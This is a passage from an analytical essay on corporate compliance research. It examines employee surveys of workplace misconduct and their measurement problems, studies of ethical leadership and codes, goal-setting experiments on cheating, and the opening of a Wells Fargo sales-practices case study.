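A company could use the idea behind the Andersen study on a smaller scale. Each year, a separate team could examine a random sample of 5,000 old expense claims, using the same methods every time. Suppose the team finds 200 false claims before the program, of which the company's ordinary checks had caught 20. After the program, it finds 140, of which the ordinary checks had caught 28. Misconduct has fallen by 30% even though the ordinary checks caught more of it. The team will miss some false claims too, but the comparison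 still works if it misses about the same share each year.

This method requires a paper trail, which harassment and cash bribes rarely leave. For those, researchers can ask employees what they have seen, whether or not anyone reported it. However, *Using Meta-Analysis/Systematic Review to Examine Corporate Compliance* (Rorie, 2022) found that in some areas of compliance, studies based on self-reports had different results from studies based on official data.

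## What large employee surveys report about misconduct and pressure

Employee surveys include misconduct that employees saw but nobody reported, so a better hotline does not by itself raise the count. The main American series is the Global Business Ethics Survey. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an association of compliance professionals, has run it with its research arm, the Ethics Resource Center, since 1994.

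### The latest American figures

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) gives the latest American results, from an online survey of 2,845 employees of for-profit companies conducted between August 2022 and January 2023. About 46% had seen at least one act in the past year that they considered a violation of the company's standards or the law. Of those, 64% reported it, and 49% of those who reported said they suffered retaliation. About 17% of all respondents felt pressure to compromise ethical standards, company policy or the law, as many Wells Fargo branch employees did under their sales targets.

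ECI reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for questions everyone answered. Only about 840 people had reported misconduct, so the margin for the retaliation rate is about 3.4 points. ECI also found a 74% retaliation rate among employees who work on the road, but only about 110 people were in that group, so the margin is about 8 points. People who had reported misconduct most often complained that other employees (25%) or a supervisor (24%) had ignored them, but a survey can't establish whether the coworkers or supervisors meant it as punishment.

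Much of the misconduct employees see is not a crime. In 2020, the most common types were favoritism (35%), managers lying to employees (25%) and conflicts of interest (23%). In the 2013 survey, only 3% of employees knew of misleading information in financial reports and 2% had seen a colleague offer a public official a bribe, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Survey*.

The overall percentage can also fall while employees see some kinds of misconduct more often. Between 2017 and 2023, it fell from 49% to 46%. Employees saw abusive behavior 17% less often, but sexual harassment 25% more often and bribes or improper gifts 16% more often.

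### Why the long trend is unclear

In early 2014, the survey looked like good news for compliance programs. As Ethical Systems' *Good News* reported, 41% of employees had observed misconduct in 2013, down from 55% in 2007. "More companies have done what they need to do," the Ethics Resource Center's president, Patricia Harned, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fewer are behaving badly at work, survey finds. What changed?*

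ECI recalculated the series for its 2021 edition of *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace*, using the share of employees at for-profit companies who had seen at least one of the 16 types of misconduct covered in every edition since 2000. On this measure, the figure was 54% in 2007 and 51% in 2013, so the drop is 3 points instead of 14.

The table compares the American figures in ECI's 2021 and 2024 reports.

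| Measure | Report | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed misconduct | 2021 | 51% | 47% | 49% | – |
| | 2024 | 43% | 49% | 50% | 46% |
| Witnesses who reported it | 2021 | 64% | 69% | 86% | – |
| | 2024 | 64% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| Retaliation after reporting | 2021 | 22% | 44% | 79% | – |
| | 2024 | – | – | 66% | 49% |
| Pressure | 2021 | – | 16% | 30% | – |
| | 2024 | – | – | 29% or 23% | 17% |

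The two reports show changes in opposite directions. From 2013 to 2017, observed misconduct fell by 4 points in one and rose by 6 in the other. From 2017 to 2020, reporting rose by 17 points in one and fell by 4 in the other. A likely reason is that ECI began calculating these rates from lists of specific violations instead of a general question. The 2024 report also gives two different figures for pressure in 2020.

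ECI also changed the possible answers. Until 2017, witnesses answered yes or no when ECI asked whether they had reported what they saw. In 2020, they could say they had reported every incident, some or none. A witness who reported one incident out of three might have answered no before but now counts as having reported. ECI acknowledges that this may account for the change in reporting. It changed the retaliation question in a similar way, so the jump from 44% to 79% is equally doubtful. For the question on pressure, it replaced yes and no with a scale of agreement.

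The pressure figure for 2020 also depends heavily on the share of managers in the sample. Top and middle managers made up about 36% of the American sample. Among top managers, 51% felt pressure, as did 63% of middle managers, compared with 12% of employees who managed nobody. Top and middle managers accounted for about 70% of everyone who felt pressure. If their share of the sample had been half as large, the overall figure would have been about 22% instead of 30%. ECI adjusted the 2020 sample for age, gender, race and region, but not for rank.

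Roughly 40% to 55% of American employees appear to see some misconduct in a year, with no clear trend since 2000. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made no obvious difference. Treasury & Risk (2007) reported that 56% had observed violations in 2007, compared with 55% in 2000.

### Other surveys and their sponsors

Other surveys give much higher or lower figures. In KPMG's *Integrity Survey 2013* (2013), 73% of American employees had observed misconduct in the past year, while the Ethics Resource Center's figure for the same year was 41%. When the Institute of Business Ethics, a British organization, and the Compliance Institute surveyed more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries, 25% had been aware of misconduct, up from 18% in 2021, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection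 Point* (2026), which covered more than 1,000 Americans, the figure was 22%.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of this range. A list of specific violations reminds people of incidents they would forget, or not think of as misconduct, if asked only a general question. When ECI used a general question in 2020, the median across 10 countries was 33%. When it used a list of 26 violations for the 2023 global edition of *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace*, which covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, the median was 65%.

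ECI called the 65% an all-time high, and Koetz and Hudson cite it to support their statement that workplace misconduct is "higher than ever". But ECI's earlier trend reports covered only 10 countries, a difference it asks readers to keep in mind. In the United States, observed misconduct fell over the same period.

Most of the organizations behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the subject. Deloitte paid for ECI's 2024 American report. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce* (2015) lists Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and KPMG among the funders of the 2013 survey. The owner of the trade publication Compliance Week has since bought ECI's membership, training and advisory businesses. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents employees, and LRN sells ethics training. LRN surveyed more than 8,500 employees in 15 countries and found that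 93% of employees who witnessed misconduct reported it at companies with strong ethical cultures, compared with 63% at companies with weak ones, according to HR Asia.

These interests may affect how the sponsors present the figures, though they don't make the figures wrong. A compliance business can cite a fall in misconduct as evidence that programs work and a rise as a reason to buy one. Harned made the first argument in 2014, and ECI's 2023 report, with its all-time high, recommends that companies adopt a "high-quality" program.

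### What executives and front-line staff say

In 2020, 55% of the top managers in ECI's American sample said their company had an effective program, compared with 23% of non-managers. The top managers were also more likely to have observed misconduct (62% versus 34%) and to have suffered retaliation after reporting it (92% versus 45%).

EY, an accounting firm whose forensic division sells compliance services, reported a similar pattern. In its *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. LRN's *The 2025 Ethics & Compliance Program Effectiveness Report* (2025) also describes a widening "disconnect between leaders and the frontline".

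Top managers may see more misconduct because complaints reach them, and rate the program highly because they are responsible for it. But ECI's pattern was new in 2020. In earlier surveys, top managers had generally seen no more misconduct than other employees, and in 2017 only 18% of them had called their program effective. Programs are unlikely to have improved that much in three years while misconduct near the top rose. Some online respondents may simply agree with most questions, and so report both a strong program and a lot of misconduct.

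### How the surveys score a strong program

The surveys' main evidence that programs and culture matter comes from comparing workplaces where they are strong with workplaces where they are weak. In ECI's 2023 American data, 18% of employees in strong ethical cultures had observed misconduct, compared with 87% in weak ones. The shares who reported pressure were 7% and 28%.

The employees who answered these questions also rated the culture. ECI asks them how strongly they agree that managers and coworkers set a good example, keep their promises and hold people accountable. It counts a culture as strong if the employee strongly agrees with every statement. 16% of employees had a strong culture and 10% had a weak one, so the comparison between them leaves out about three-quarters of the sample.

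ECI scores programs in a similar way. It asks employees whether they know of seven elements, including written standards, training and a reporting line, and whether they see six signs that the program works, such as being able to raise concerns and the company not rewarding questionable behavior. ECI calls a program "underdeveloped" if the employee knows of none of the elements and sees none of the signs. Employees who knew of all seven elements and saw five or six of the signs were 172% more likely to report misconduct than those with underdeveloped programs. ECI relies on employees' answers and doesn't inspect the company, so two employees of the scanner maker could put the same program in opposite categories.

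ECI's *Measuring the Impact of Ethics & Compliance Programs* (2018) rated programs on a finer scale, using a survey of 5,101 American employees. Among employees who witnessed misconduct, 34% of those without a program reported it, compared with 79% of those with a minimum program and 93% of those with a high-quality one. According to ECI's *State of Ethics in Large Companies*, companies with at least 90,000 employees have half as many violations if their program is effective. ECI also measured these violations by surveying employees.

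### From a strong program to less misconduct

Common-source bias could produce such differences even if programs had no effect, because the same employee supplies both answers. Suppose the scanner maker has 1,000 employees, all under the same program. Half are happy in their jobs. Of these, 80% rate the program as strong and 30% remember seeing misconduct. Of the unhappy half, 20% rate it as strong and 60% remember seeing misconduct. Within each half, employees' ratings of the program are unrelated to whether they remember seeing misconduct.

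Suppose 36% of the 500 employees who call their company's program strong have seen misconduct, compared with 54% of the other 500. A researcher might credit the program with this difference, even though all 1,000 employees have the same program. Many academic surveys, including Kaptein's survey of 2,390 American employees, have the same weakness.

ECI's 2018 data suggest that the problem is serious. ECI compared how often employees experienced a set of favorable outcomes, based on whether they thought their company had each feature of a good program. Among employees who said the company expected them to consider its values in business decisions, 39% had favorable outcomes, compared with 1% of those who said it did not. The gap was much smaller for written standards (37% against 16%) and for a hotline (36% against 15%). As with codes and their enforcement, the link is stronger for the feature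 that is more a matter of opinion.

The 17 favorable outcomes are also mostly opinions, such as that top managers keep their promises. Only one, that employees do not bend the rules, directly describes misconduct. Another, that employees can question management's decisions without fear of retaliation, is similar to one of the program features, that the company does not retaliate against people who report. Questions this similar would produce a strong correlation even if neither values nor a hotline had any effect, although someone who thinks culture matters most would also expect values to matter more than a hotline.

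Misconduct can also lower employees' ratings of a program, just as it can lower their ratings of enforcement. In the Ethics Resource Center's *The State of Ethics in Large Companies* (2015), one sign of an effective program is that the company doesn't reward questionable practices, even when they produce good results. An employee who sees the company reward a bribe must therefore give the program a lower score. Similarly, a salesman whose manager tells him to backdate an order can report both pressure and misconduct. In 2023, 84% of employees who felt pressure had observed misconduct, compared with 32% of those who did not.

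For groups of equal size, the gap between 18% and 87% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69, three times the 0.23 that Schell-Busey found for top management's support. The difference is partly because ECI compared only the two extremes, and the overlap between its questions probably also contributes.

Training can create the opposite error by teaching employees to notice more misconduct. Suppose 600 of the scanner maker's 1,000 employees come across a violation in a year and half of them recognize it, so 300 tell a survey company that they have seen misconduct. After a good course, only 450 come across a violation, but 80% recognize it, so 360 say they have seen misconduct. ECI counts the ability to identify risky situations as a favorable outcome, so a program that succeeds by this standard could raise observed misconduct while reducing actual misconduct.

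What employees see also depends on where they work. In 2023, 29% of remote employees had observed misconduct, compared with 50% of those on site. ECI acknowledges that distance from coworkers may explain part of the difference.

Researchers could remove much of the common-source bias by asking half of each company's employees about the program and the other half about misconduct, and comparing companies. ECI's national sample is not suited to this because its respondents work for many different employers. Ethisphere, which assesses compliance programs, has more suitable data. Its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies. Splitting the employees would not solve the other two problems, though, and companies that take part in such an assessment may be unusually interested in ethics.

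### What the surveys establish anyway

The surveys are good evidence that companies never hear about much of the misconduct their employees see. In ECI's latest American data, 36% of witnesses did not report the misconduct, and in Ethisphere's data, half did not. Even at the highest reporting rate in the table, 14% of witnesses did not report it.

Employees also overestimate how likely they are to speak up. According to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, more than 85% say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it report it.

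The link between programs and reporting is somewhat more convincing than the link between programs and misconduct. ECI found that its program scores predicted reporting better than its culture scores did, while culture was more closely linked to misconduct and pressure. If employees' answers only reflected how they felt about their company, both scores should predict every outcome about equally well. This argument is limited because ECI's categories for programs and culture are not equivalent. Reporting may also affect program scores, since employees who report something may learn about the hotline by using it.

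Employees' perceptions are most useful for explaining why witnesses stay silent, because someone who expects a report to achieve nothing may not make one, even if that expectation is wrong. In 2020, 35% of American non-managers said they had kept an incident to themselves because they did not believe the company would act, and 32% said they had done so because they did not trust the company to keep their report anonymous.

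## Whether leaders matter more than the document

An employee who thinks a report would achieve nothing is judging the manager who would receive it and the executives who would have to support that manager. Researchers who think culture matters most believe employees judge the whole code by the company's leaders, so these researchers need a way to measure leadership.

### How researchers measure ethical leadership

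In *Ethical leadership*, Brown, Treviño and Harrison (2005) proposed a widely used definition of the term. Ethical leaders behave in ways that followers consider appropriate, for example by being honest and fair. They also encourage this behavior in others by talking with them about ethics, rewarding and disciplining them, and making principled decisions. This encouragement matters because employees can't learn much from a boss who is privately honest but never mentions ethics. The definition draws on the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people learn by watching what others do and what happens to them as a result.

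Brown and colleagues wrote 48 statements about leaders, tried them on 154 MBA students and eventually kept ten. Employees rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and the average is the boss's score. The statements cover, among other things, whether the boss listens to employees, can be trusted, disciplines people who violate ethical standards, sets an example of doing things the right way, and judges success by how people got their results as well as by the results themselves.

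The score partly measures whether employees like their boss. Brown and colleagues asked 20 academics what each of the ten statements described. Three statements, on trust, listening and caring about employees' interests, fit ordinary considerateness about as well as ethical leadership, or better. The statement about discipline is the closest to code enforcement, but in most of the samples it had the weakest link to the rest of the scale. A well-liked boss who never disciplined anyone could still score 4.6 out of 5.

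The score also depends on who fills in the survey. Brown and colleagues compared their scale with an older measure of whether a boss acts as a moral role model. When 123 business students each rated a boss on both, the correlation was 0.71. In 183 work groups at a financial services company, different employees rated their shared boss on each measure, and the correlation was only 0.20. Part of this drop is noise, since each group averaged fewer than two raters per measure, but much of the 0.71 probably came from having one person answer both sets of questions.

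A third set of employees at the company described their work group. The boss's score correlated at 0.17 with employees' willingness to bring problems to the boss, and at between 0.16 and 0.24 with fair treatment, extra effort and similar outcomes. None of these outcomes was misconduct.

### From executives through supervisors to staff

Tone at the top is what senior executives signal, through their words and actions, about whether rules matter. Some researchers think it has the most influence on employees, because executives set the company's values. Others point to supervisors, who see employees every day and hand out many of the rewards and punishments. *How low does ethical leadership flow* (Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues, 2009) tested a combination of the two views, in which supervisors imitate executives and staff imitate supervisors.

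The study covered 195 departments at 160 organizations in the southeastern United States. In each department, a contact person gave surveys to five employees and the manager. Nearly 900 employees rated both top management and their own manager on the ten-statement scale. Employees and managers also reported separately how often people in the department did 12 things, such as taking property without permission or coming in late.

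The table shows standardized coefficients for the relationship between ethical leadership and this misconduct. A coefficient of −0.34 means that misconduct was 0.34 standard deviations lower when a manager's score was one standard deviation higher, with factors such as department size held constant.

| Whose ethical leadership | Misconduct as managers reported it | Misconduct as employees reported it |
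|---|---|---|
| Top management, considered alone | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Department manager, considered alone | −0.34 | −0.44 |
| Top management, holding the manager's score constant | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Department manager, holding top management's score constant | −0.43 | −0.44 |

Top management's link with misconduct is no longer significant once the department manager's score is held constant (0.12 and −0.01). The coefficient between the two leadership scores was 0.72. Multiplying this by −0.43 gives −0.31, the part of top management's link that runs through the manager. Adding the direct part, 0.12, gives −0.19, close to the −0.18 in the first row. Mayer and colleagues conclude that executives influence staff, but only through supervisors.

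The same numbers could arise without any influence from executives. A salesman in a regional office of the scanner maker may never have met the chief executive. If his own manager is honest, he may assume that the people above her are too. Top management's score would then follow the manager's score and would not improve the prediction of misconduct beyond what the manager's score already provides, as in the table.

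Mayer and colleagues checked part of this by taking ratings of top management from half of each department's employees and ratings of the department manager from the other half. The coefficient between the two scores fell from 0.72 to 0.36, and the department manager still accounted for the link between top management and misconduct. The two scores are therefore related even when different employees give them, though coworkers who share a boss may also share assumptions about executives.

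Most of the 12 acts are also minor and visible to a supervisor, so the study provides little evidence about fraud in the head office or about executives who break the code themselves.

In the one earlier study of ethical leadership and misconduct, Detert, Treviño and others (2007) used an objective measure. They compared restaurants' actual food costs with what the food should have cost, since theft and waste both widen the gap. They found no significant link with ethical leadership, and suggested that low-paid restaurant work might be a special case because it poses few ambiguous ethical questions.

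### What a code adds once managers are counted

*From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009), an earlier version of *Toward Effective Codes*, compares leaders with the code most directly. Kaptein asked 2,390 Americans at organizations with more than 200 employees how often in the past year they had seen, or had first-hand knowledge of, acts such as misleading customers or offering improper gifts. He then tried to predict their answers, adding one group of factors at a time.

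| Factors added at each step | Variance explained so far | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, location and rank | 0.5% | – |
| Whether the employer has a code | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| How often the company communicates about it | 5.1% | 2.7 |
| Whether that communication is accessible, clear and useful | 16.0% | 10.9 |
| How many of 20 issues the code covers | 17.7% | 1.7 |
| Whether senior and local managers embed the code | 30.9% | 13.2 |

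The gains depend on the order in which the factors are entered, because the factors overlap. Employees who find the code clear also tend to think well of their managers and to know of more issues it covers. Any gain the factors share is counted under whichever is entered first. The number of issues adds only 1.7 points in the table, but it added 10.5 when Kaptein entered it immediately after the existence of a code.

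The figure for managers is fairly reliable, because they were added to the regression last and still contributed 13 points. The 11 points for good communication are more doubtful. Its coefficient was −0.39 when it was first added but only −0.10 once managers were included, so much of its apparent benefit may come from managers who explain the code well.

Employees saw less misconduct where managers embedded the code, and the association was stronger for local managers (a coefficient of −0.37) than for senior managers (−0.17). This fits Mayer and colleagues' finding that immediate bosses matter more. Where local managers embedded the code, employees saw relatively little misconduct even if senior managers hardly embedded it. In the quarter of cases where both levels did worst at embedding the code, its existence, content and communication made no significant difference.

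But the question about misconduct covered acts by "employees or managers", and local managers are the ones employees can observe. If a supervisor harasses her staff, an employee will count the harassment as misconduct and also rate local managers lower because of it. The coefficient of −0.37 partly reflects this overlap.

Kaptein's measure of embedding is also broader than leadership by example. Employees rated whether managers were good role models, were approachable, knew what went on, would never authorize misconduct to meet business goals, would respond properly to misconduct, and set reasonable performance goals. Responding to misconduct is enforcement, and critics of sales targets want reasonable goals. The 13 points therefore support three of the four views: that enforcement works, that leaders matter, and that targets matter.

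In the full model, having a code and communicating about it often were each associated with slightly *more* observed misconduct (coefficients of about 0.05). Kaptein suggests that codes may make employees better at noticing violations. The result is also hard to interpret because it is unclear how he treated missing answers from employees without a code, who could not rate its clarity or content. He writes that he excluded them from those parts of the analysis, yet his models include the same number of employees at every step.

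### What employees think the program is for

In a 1999 survey, Treviño and colleagues asked employees what they believed about their company's motives. Approaches based on shared values did best, and the belief that a program existed only to protect top management did the most harm. A culture in which employees look out only for themselves was also among the most harmful features.

*Modeling the Message* (Killingsworth, 2012) gives more detail on the research, which measured seven outcomes, including less unethical conduct, more reporting of violations and better decisions, and nine features of company culture, such as open discussion of ethics, fair treatment, and commitment from executives and supervisors. All nine features were significantly associated with all seven outcomes, and culture mattered more than whether the program emphasized values or obedience. A result this uniform may partly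 reflect common-source bias.

Workforce's *Are you thinking of instituting an ethics/compliance program* summarizes what appears to be the same survey, which covered more than 2,800 employees, and credits it to Arthur Andersen. According to the summary, a program that employees think protects top management can lead to more unethical conduct than having no program. The survey could not test this claim because all six companies had programs. It could show only that cynical employees reported more misconduct than trusting ones.

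Killingsworth also cites a private 2007 study by a compliance council of the Corporate Executive Board, a research and advisory company. The council reduced 45 possible predictors of misconduct to five, and the strongest was employees' fear of retaliation and discomfort with speaking up. Differences in formal compliance controls did not seem to matter much.

### What counts as culture

Treviño and Kaptein each led the development of a questionnaire on ethical culture. Roy, Newman and colleagues (2023) reviewed 89 works in *Ethical Culture in Organizations* and found that these two questionnaires were the most popular, but that researchers had no agreed definition of ethical culture. The questionnaire from Treviño's group has 21 questions about leaders, norms, rewards, punishment and codes. Some critics think it measures ethical climate, meaning employees' shared view of what is right, rather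 than culture.

Kaptein developed a 58-question survey from 150 cases of misconduct. It covers whether expectations are clear, managers follow them, employees have the time and means to meet them, people can discuss problems openly, and violations are visible and punished.

Both questionnaires count formal controls as culture. If the scanner maker starts dismissing salesmen who pay bribes, a supporter of compliance programs would call this better enforcement, and Kaptein's questionnaire would record it as a better culture. The claim that culture matters more than programs therefore depends partly on how culture is defined. A fair test would have to separate what leaders do from what the formal program makes them do.

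### What the pooled studies add

Peng and Kim (2020), in *A meta-analytic test of the differential pathways linking ethical leadership*, pooled 301 samples with 103,354 people. They compared three ways a leader might influence staff: a good personal relationship, the ethical culture, and employees' identification with the company. The relationship best explained why people with ethical leaders did their jobs better. Ethical culture was the strongest predictor of counterproductive behavior, which includes theft and other misconduct. This suggests that a leader can have a good relationship with employees without making them more honest.

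Few of the original studies had tested such explanations. Of 70 that Peng and Kim examined more closely, 36 justified their predictions with the theory that employees learn from their leaders, but only six of those tried to measure that learning.

Harun and Mohd Taib's 2025 review, *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, covered 129 studies of misconduct meant to help the company, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. Such misconduct matters for codes because the employee may think he is being loyal. The review found a moderate positive link between unethical leadership and this kind of misconduct, but the results varied widely. Two of three checks pointed to possible publication bias, while the third showed too little sign of missing studies to justify changing the estimate. Schell-Busey's earlier correlation of 0.23 for top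 management's support was also modest.

### Whether the boss causes the behavior

All these correlations could come partly from employees reacting to the same manager in different ways. Mayer and colleagues report that employees' departments accounted for only 7% of the differences in how they rated their managers, though another statistic in the paper implies a figure closer to a quarter. Either way, most of the variation was among people rating the same manager, so her conduct can't explain all of it.

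Causation may also run from staff to boss. A manager whose salesmen pad their expenses may become suspicious and harsh, and they may then rate her as unfair. A manager with honest staff can be relaxed and trusting, and would get a high score for ethical leadership even if she had done nothing to make them honest.

Researchers can investigate whether bad bosses cause misconduct or the reverse by surveying the same people more than once. Suppose they survey the scanner maker's employees in January and June. If bad bosses cause misconduct, employees with bad bosses in January should behave worse in June than colleagues who behaved equally well in January but had better bosses. If misconduct causes bosses to become worse, employees who misbehaved in January should have worse bosses in June than colleagues who behaved better in January but had equally bad bosses then.

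*Are bad leaders indeed bad for employees* (2024) is a meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time. After adjusting for earlier levels, the researchers found that destructive leadership did not significantly predict employees' later negative behavior, such as workplace deviance, but that such behavior did predict later destructive leadership.

This is the most serious challenge to the claim that leaders determine conduct, but it has limits. The meta-analysis concerns destructive leaders, and a manager who shouts at her staff may still refuse to let them pay bribes. The method can also miss an effect that levels off before the first survey. If a new manager changes her team's habits in the weeks before a January survey, a June survey may show no further change.

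Randomly assigning bosses would settle the direction of causation, but companies rarely do this, so researchers have instead varied what leaders say. In an experiment by Reynolds and colleagues (2010), which Killingsworth describes, business students played managers and completed a set of office tasks. One task was to read a memo in which the chief executive praised either a culture of success, where "we do what it takes", or a culture of doing what is right. The students later filed an insurance claim that they could inflate.

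The memo had little effect on students who thought business was not especially moral, and few of them inflated the claim. According to Killingsworth, students who strongly believed that business is moral and read the "do what it takes" memo were 33 times more likely to inflate it than the average participant. This figure is probably a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of percentages. A ratio of percentages could be that high only if no more than about 3% of participants inflated their claims. The experiment is still useful evidence, because the memos were assigned at random and the memo did not mention insurance.

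Other experiments had mixed results. Kaptein cites Petersen and Krings, who concluded from experiments on employment discrimination that codes become "toothless tigers" if management doesn't follow them. In the study by Kotzian and colleagues, the board's signature on a code improved intentions, but in Simpson's vignettes top management's support for ethics made almost no difference. In most of this work, participants responded to a message or a story about leaders they would never meet. Real bosses can promote or dismiss their employees, so the experiments may understate leaders' influence.

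Employees' ratings of their manager therefore predict misconduct better than the existence of a code does. In Mayer and colleagues' data, these ratings explained 18% of the variance in misconduct reported by employees and 12% in misconduct reported by the manager. The existence of a code explained about 2% in Kaptein's data, although employees there reported both the code and the misconduct. It is plausible but unproven that leaders also have a larger effect on misconduct than the document, and the studies that followed people over time count against the simplest form of that claim.

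Kaptein's data also suggest that leaders and documents work better together. The association between broader codes and less misconduct was stronger where local managers embedded the codes. A supervisor who wants to stop "consulting fees" can point to a rule that names them. Her salesmen have more reason to read that rule if they have seen her turn down an order because of it.

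## Whether targets and pay override the rules: Wells Fargo

A supervisor who turns down an order rather than pay a "consulting fee" still has a sales target to meet, and so do her salesmen. Experiments offer some evidence that hard targets lead people to cheat. The most complete evidence from a real company comes from Wells Fargo, an American bank that fired about 5,300 employees over five years for cheating related to its sales goals.

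### Cheating by people who just miss a goal

Hundreds of studies have found that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether such goals also make people cheat. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers told 57 of them to do their best. Another 44 had a goal of nine words per round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had reached. The remaining 53 had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

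The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and marked on a separate sheet whether they had made nine words in each round. The researchers left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets in different sealed boxes. But each student had received a different set of letters in a final round, so the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning the student's name.

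| Group | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | Claimed nine after making exactly eight |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal without money | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal with $2 per round | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Students without a goal gained nothing by claiming nine words, so most of their false claims were probably counting mistakes. The higher rates in the other groups suggest deliberate lying, mainly after near misses. Students who had a goal and lied in only some rounds averaged 7.46 words in the rounds when they lied and 5.00 in the rounds when they told the truth. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit. By this logic, a salesman at the scanner maker who has sold nine of his ten machines by late December would be more likely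 to cheat than one who has sold four.

The result for goals without money depends on the researchers' use of one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the difference between 22.7% and 10.5% would not be significant (p of about 0.10), while the difference for paid goals would be. The two groups with goals did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show how much the money mattered. The experiment also had no penalties, and about 70% of the students who could earn money still never lied.

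The same researchers had earlier reported eight scenario studies in *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (2002). Respondents thought that people who had missed a goal were more likely to behave unethically than people who had met one or were just doing their best. A later study, *Motivated to disengage*, argues that the rewards for reaching a goal are only part of the explanation. It focuses on people's commitment to the goal and on moral disengagement, the ways they excuse their own conduct to themselves.

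Rewards for an illegal act made almost no difference in Simpson's vignettes. This is weak evidence against the word experiment's result, because Simpson's participants only read about a reward, without having just missed a goal of their own.

### The dispute over goal setting

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, with careful doses and a warning label. They wrote that goals can lead employees to use dishonest methods to reach them or to lie about having reached them. The retailer Sears set its car repair staff a quota of $147 an hour, and mechanics charged customers for repairs they did not need. At the eye care company Bausch and Lomb, employees reported sales that never took place.

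Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading researchers on goal setting, replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009) that the case against goals was largely a collection of anecdotes. They accepted that the word experiment showed cheating but asked, "is this a typical finding?" In a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that it was not, but said this was because most experiments on goals give participants no opportunity to cheat.

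That is a fair answer about the experiments, but Locke and Latham are right about the anecdotes. Nearly every large company sets targets, so nearly every scandal will involve one, whether or not the target caused it. A better test would be to follow one company as its targets rise and fall, which Wells Fargo's records let us do roughly.

### How Wells Fargo's sales goals worked

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which tried to sell each customer as many products as possible. The main account of what happened is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors. Their law firm, Shearman & Sterling, conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

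Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank from 2007, and her finance chief, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the yearly sales goals. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region passed its goals down to its branches and bankers, who could check their progress on a scorecard updated daily. Other reports ranked the districts. Every January the bank raised the daily targets in a campaign called "Jump into January". In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed two lines, and other managers ran between them to a whiteboard to report their sales.

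The bonuses for bankers were fairly small. In early 2012, a banker could earn $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for 11 and $800 for 13. Going from 11 to 13 a day meant about 126 more sales in a quarter, so the extra $300 came to about $2.40 for each additional sale.

Bankers had more reason to worry about their jobs than about their bonuses. Promotions depended heavily on sales, and after 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to the sales goals. Many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed the goals, and witnesses said some had lost theirs, though the investigation could not establish how many. Shearman & Sterling reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had left over sales misconduct and found that they often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. Employees may have blamed pressure because fear is a more sympathetic excuse than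 greed, but the bonuses were small enough to make their explanation believable.

Some bankers opened accounts or ordered cards without asking the customer, and others signed up relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

The bank's checks on quality led to new kinds of cheating. To discourage useless accounts, the bank tracked how many new accounts customers funded, and bankers sometimes got credit for a sale only if the account received a deposit. Some bankers moved money from a customer's existing account into an unauthorized new one, which was called simulated funding. The bank also surveyed customers by telephone, so some employees entered false phone numbers for customers who might complain. At one branch, at least 192 phone numbers were deleted as a result.

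### The rules and how the bank enforced them

On paper, Wells Fargo had the main elements of a good compliance program. It had a code of ethics and a hotline, the EthicsLine, for reporting violations anonymously. In 2002 the Community Bank set up a task force on sales misconduct. The task force created training on which sales were acceptable, the consequences of cheating and how to report it. The bank later added more training and a team that looked for suspicious patterns in accounts.

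Wells Fargo also punished employees who cheated on sales. Its internal investigators found 63 cases in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. By 2013, the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 employees a year for cheating, or about 1% of its workforce. The investigators appear to have worked independently of the managers whose staff they investigated. The bank enforced its rules against thousands of people, so this isn't simple decoupling.

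The hotline is harder to judge. Former employees told journalists that the bank had retaliated against them for using it or raising concerns in other ways. The directors had found no pattern of retaliation when they published their report, but they had not finished their review. The lawyers wanted to interview 11 former employees about retaliation, but only three agreed.

### Accounts and dismissals

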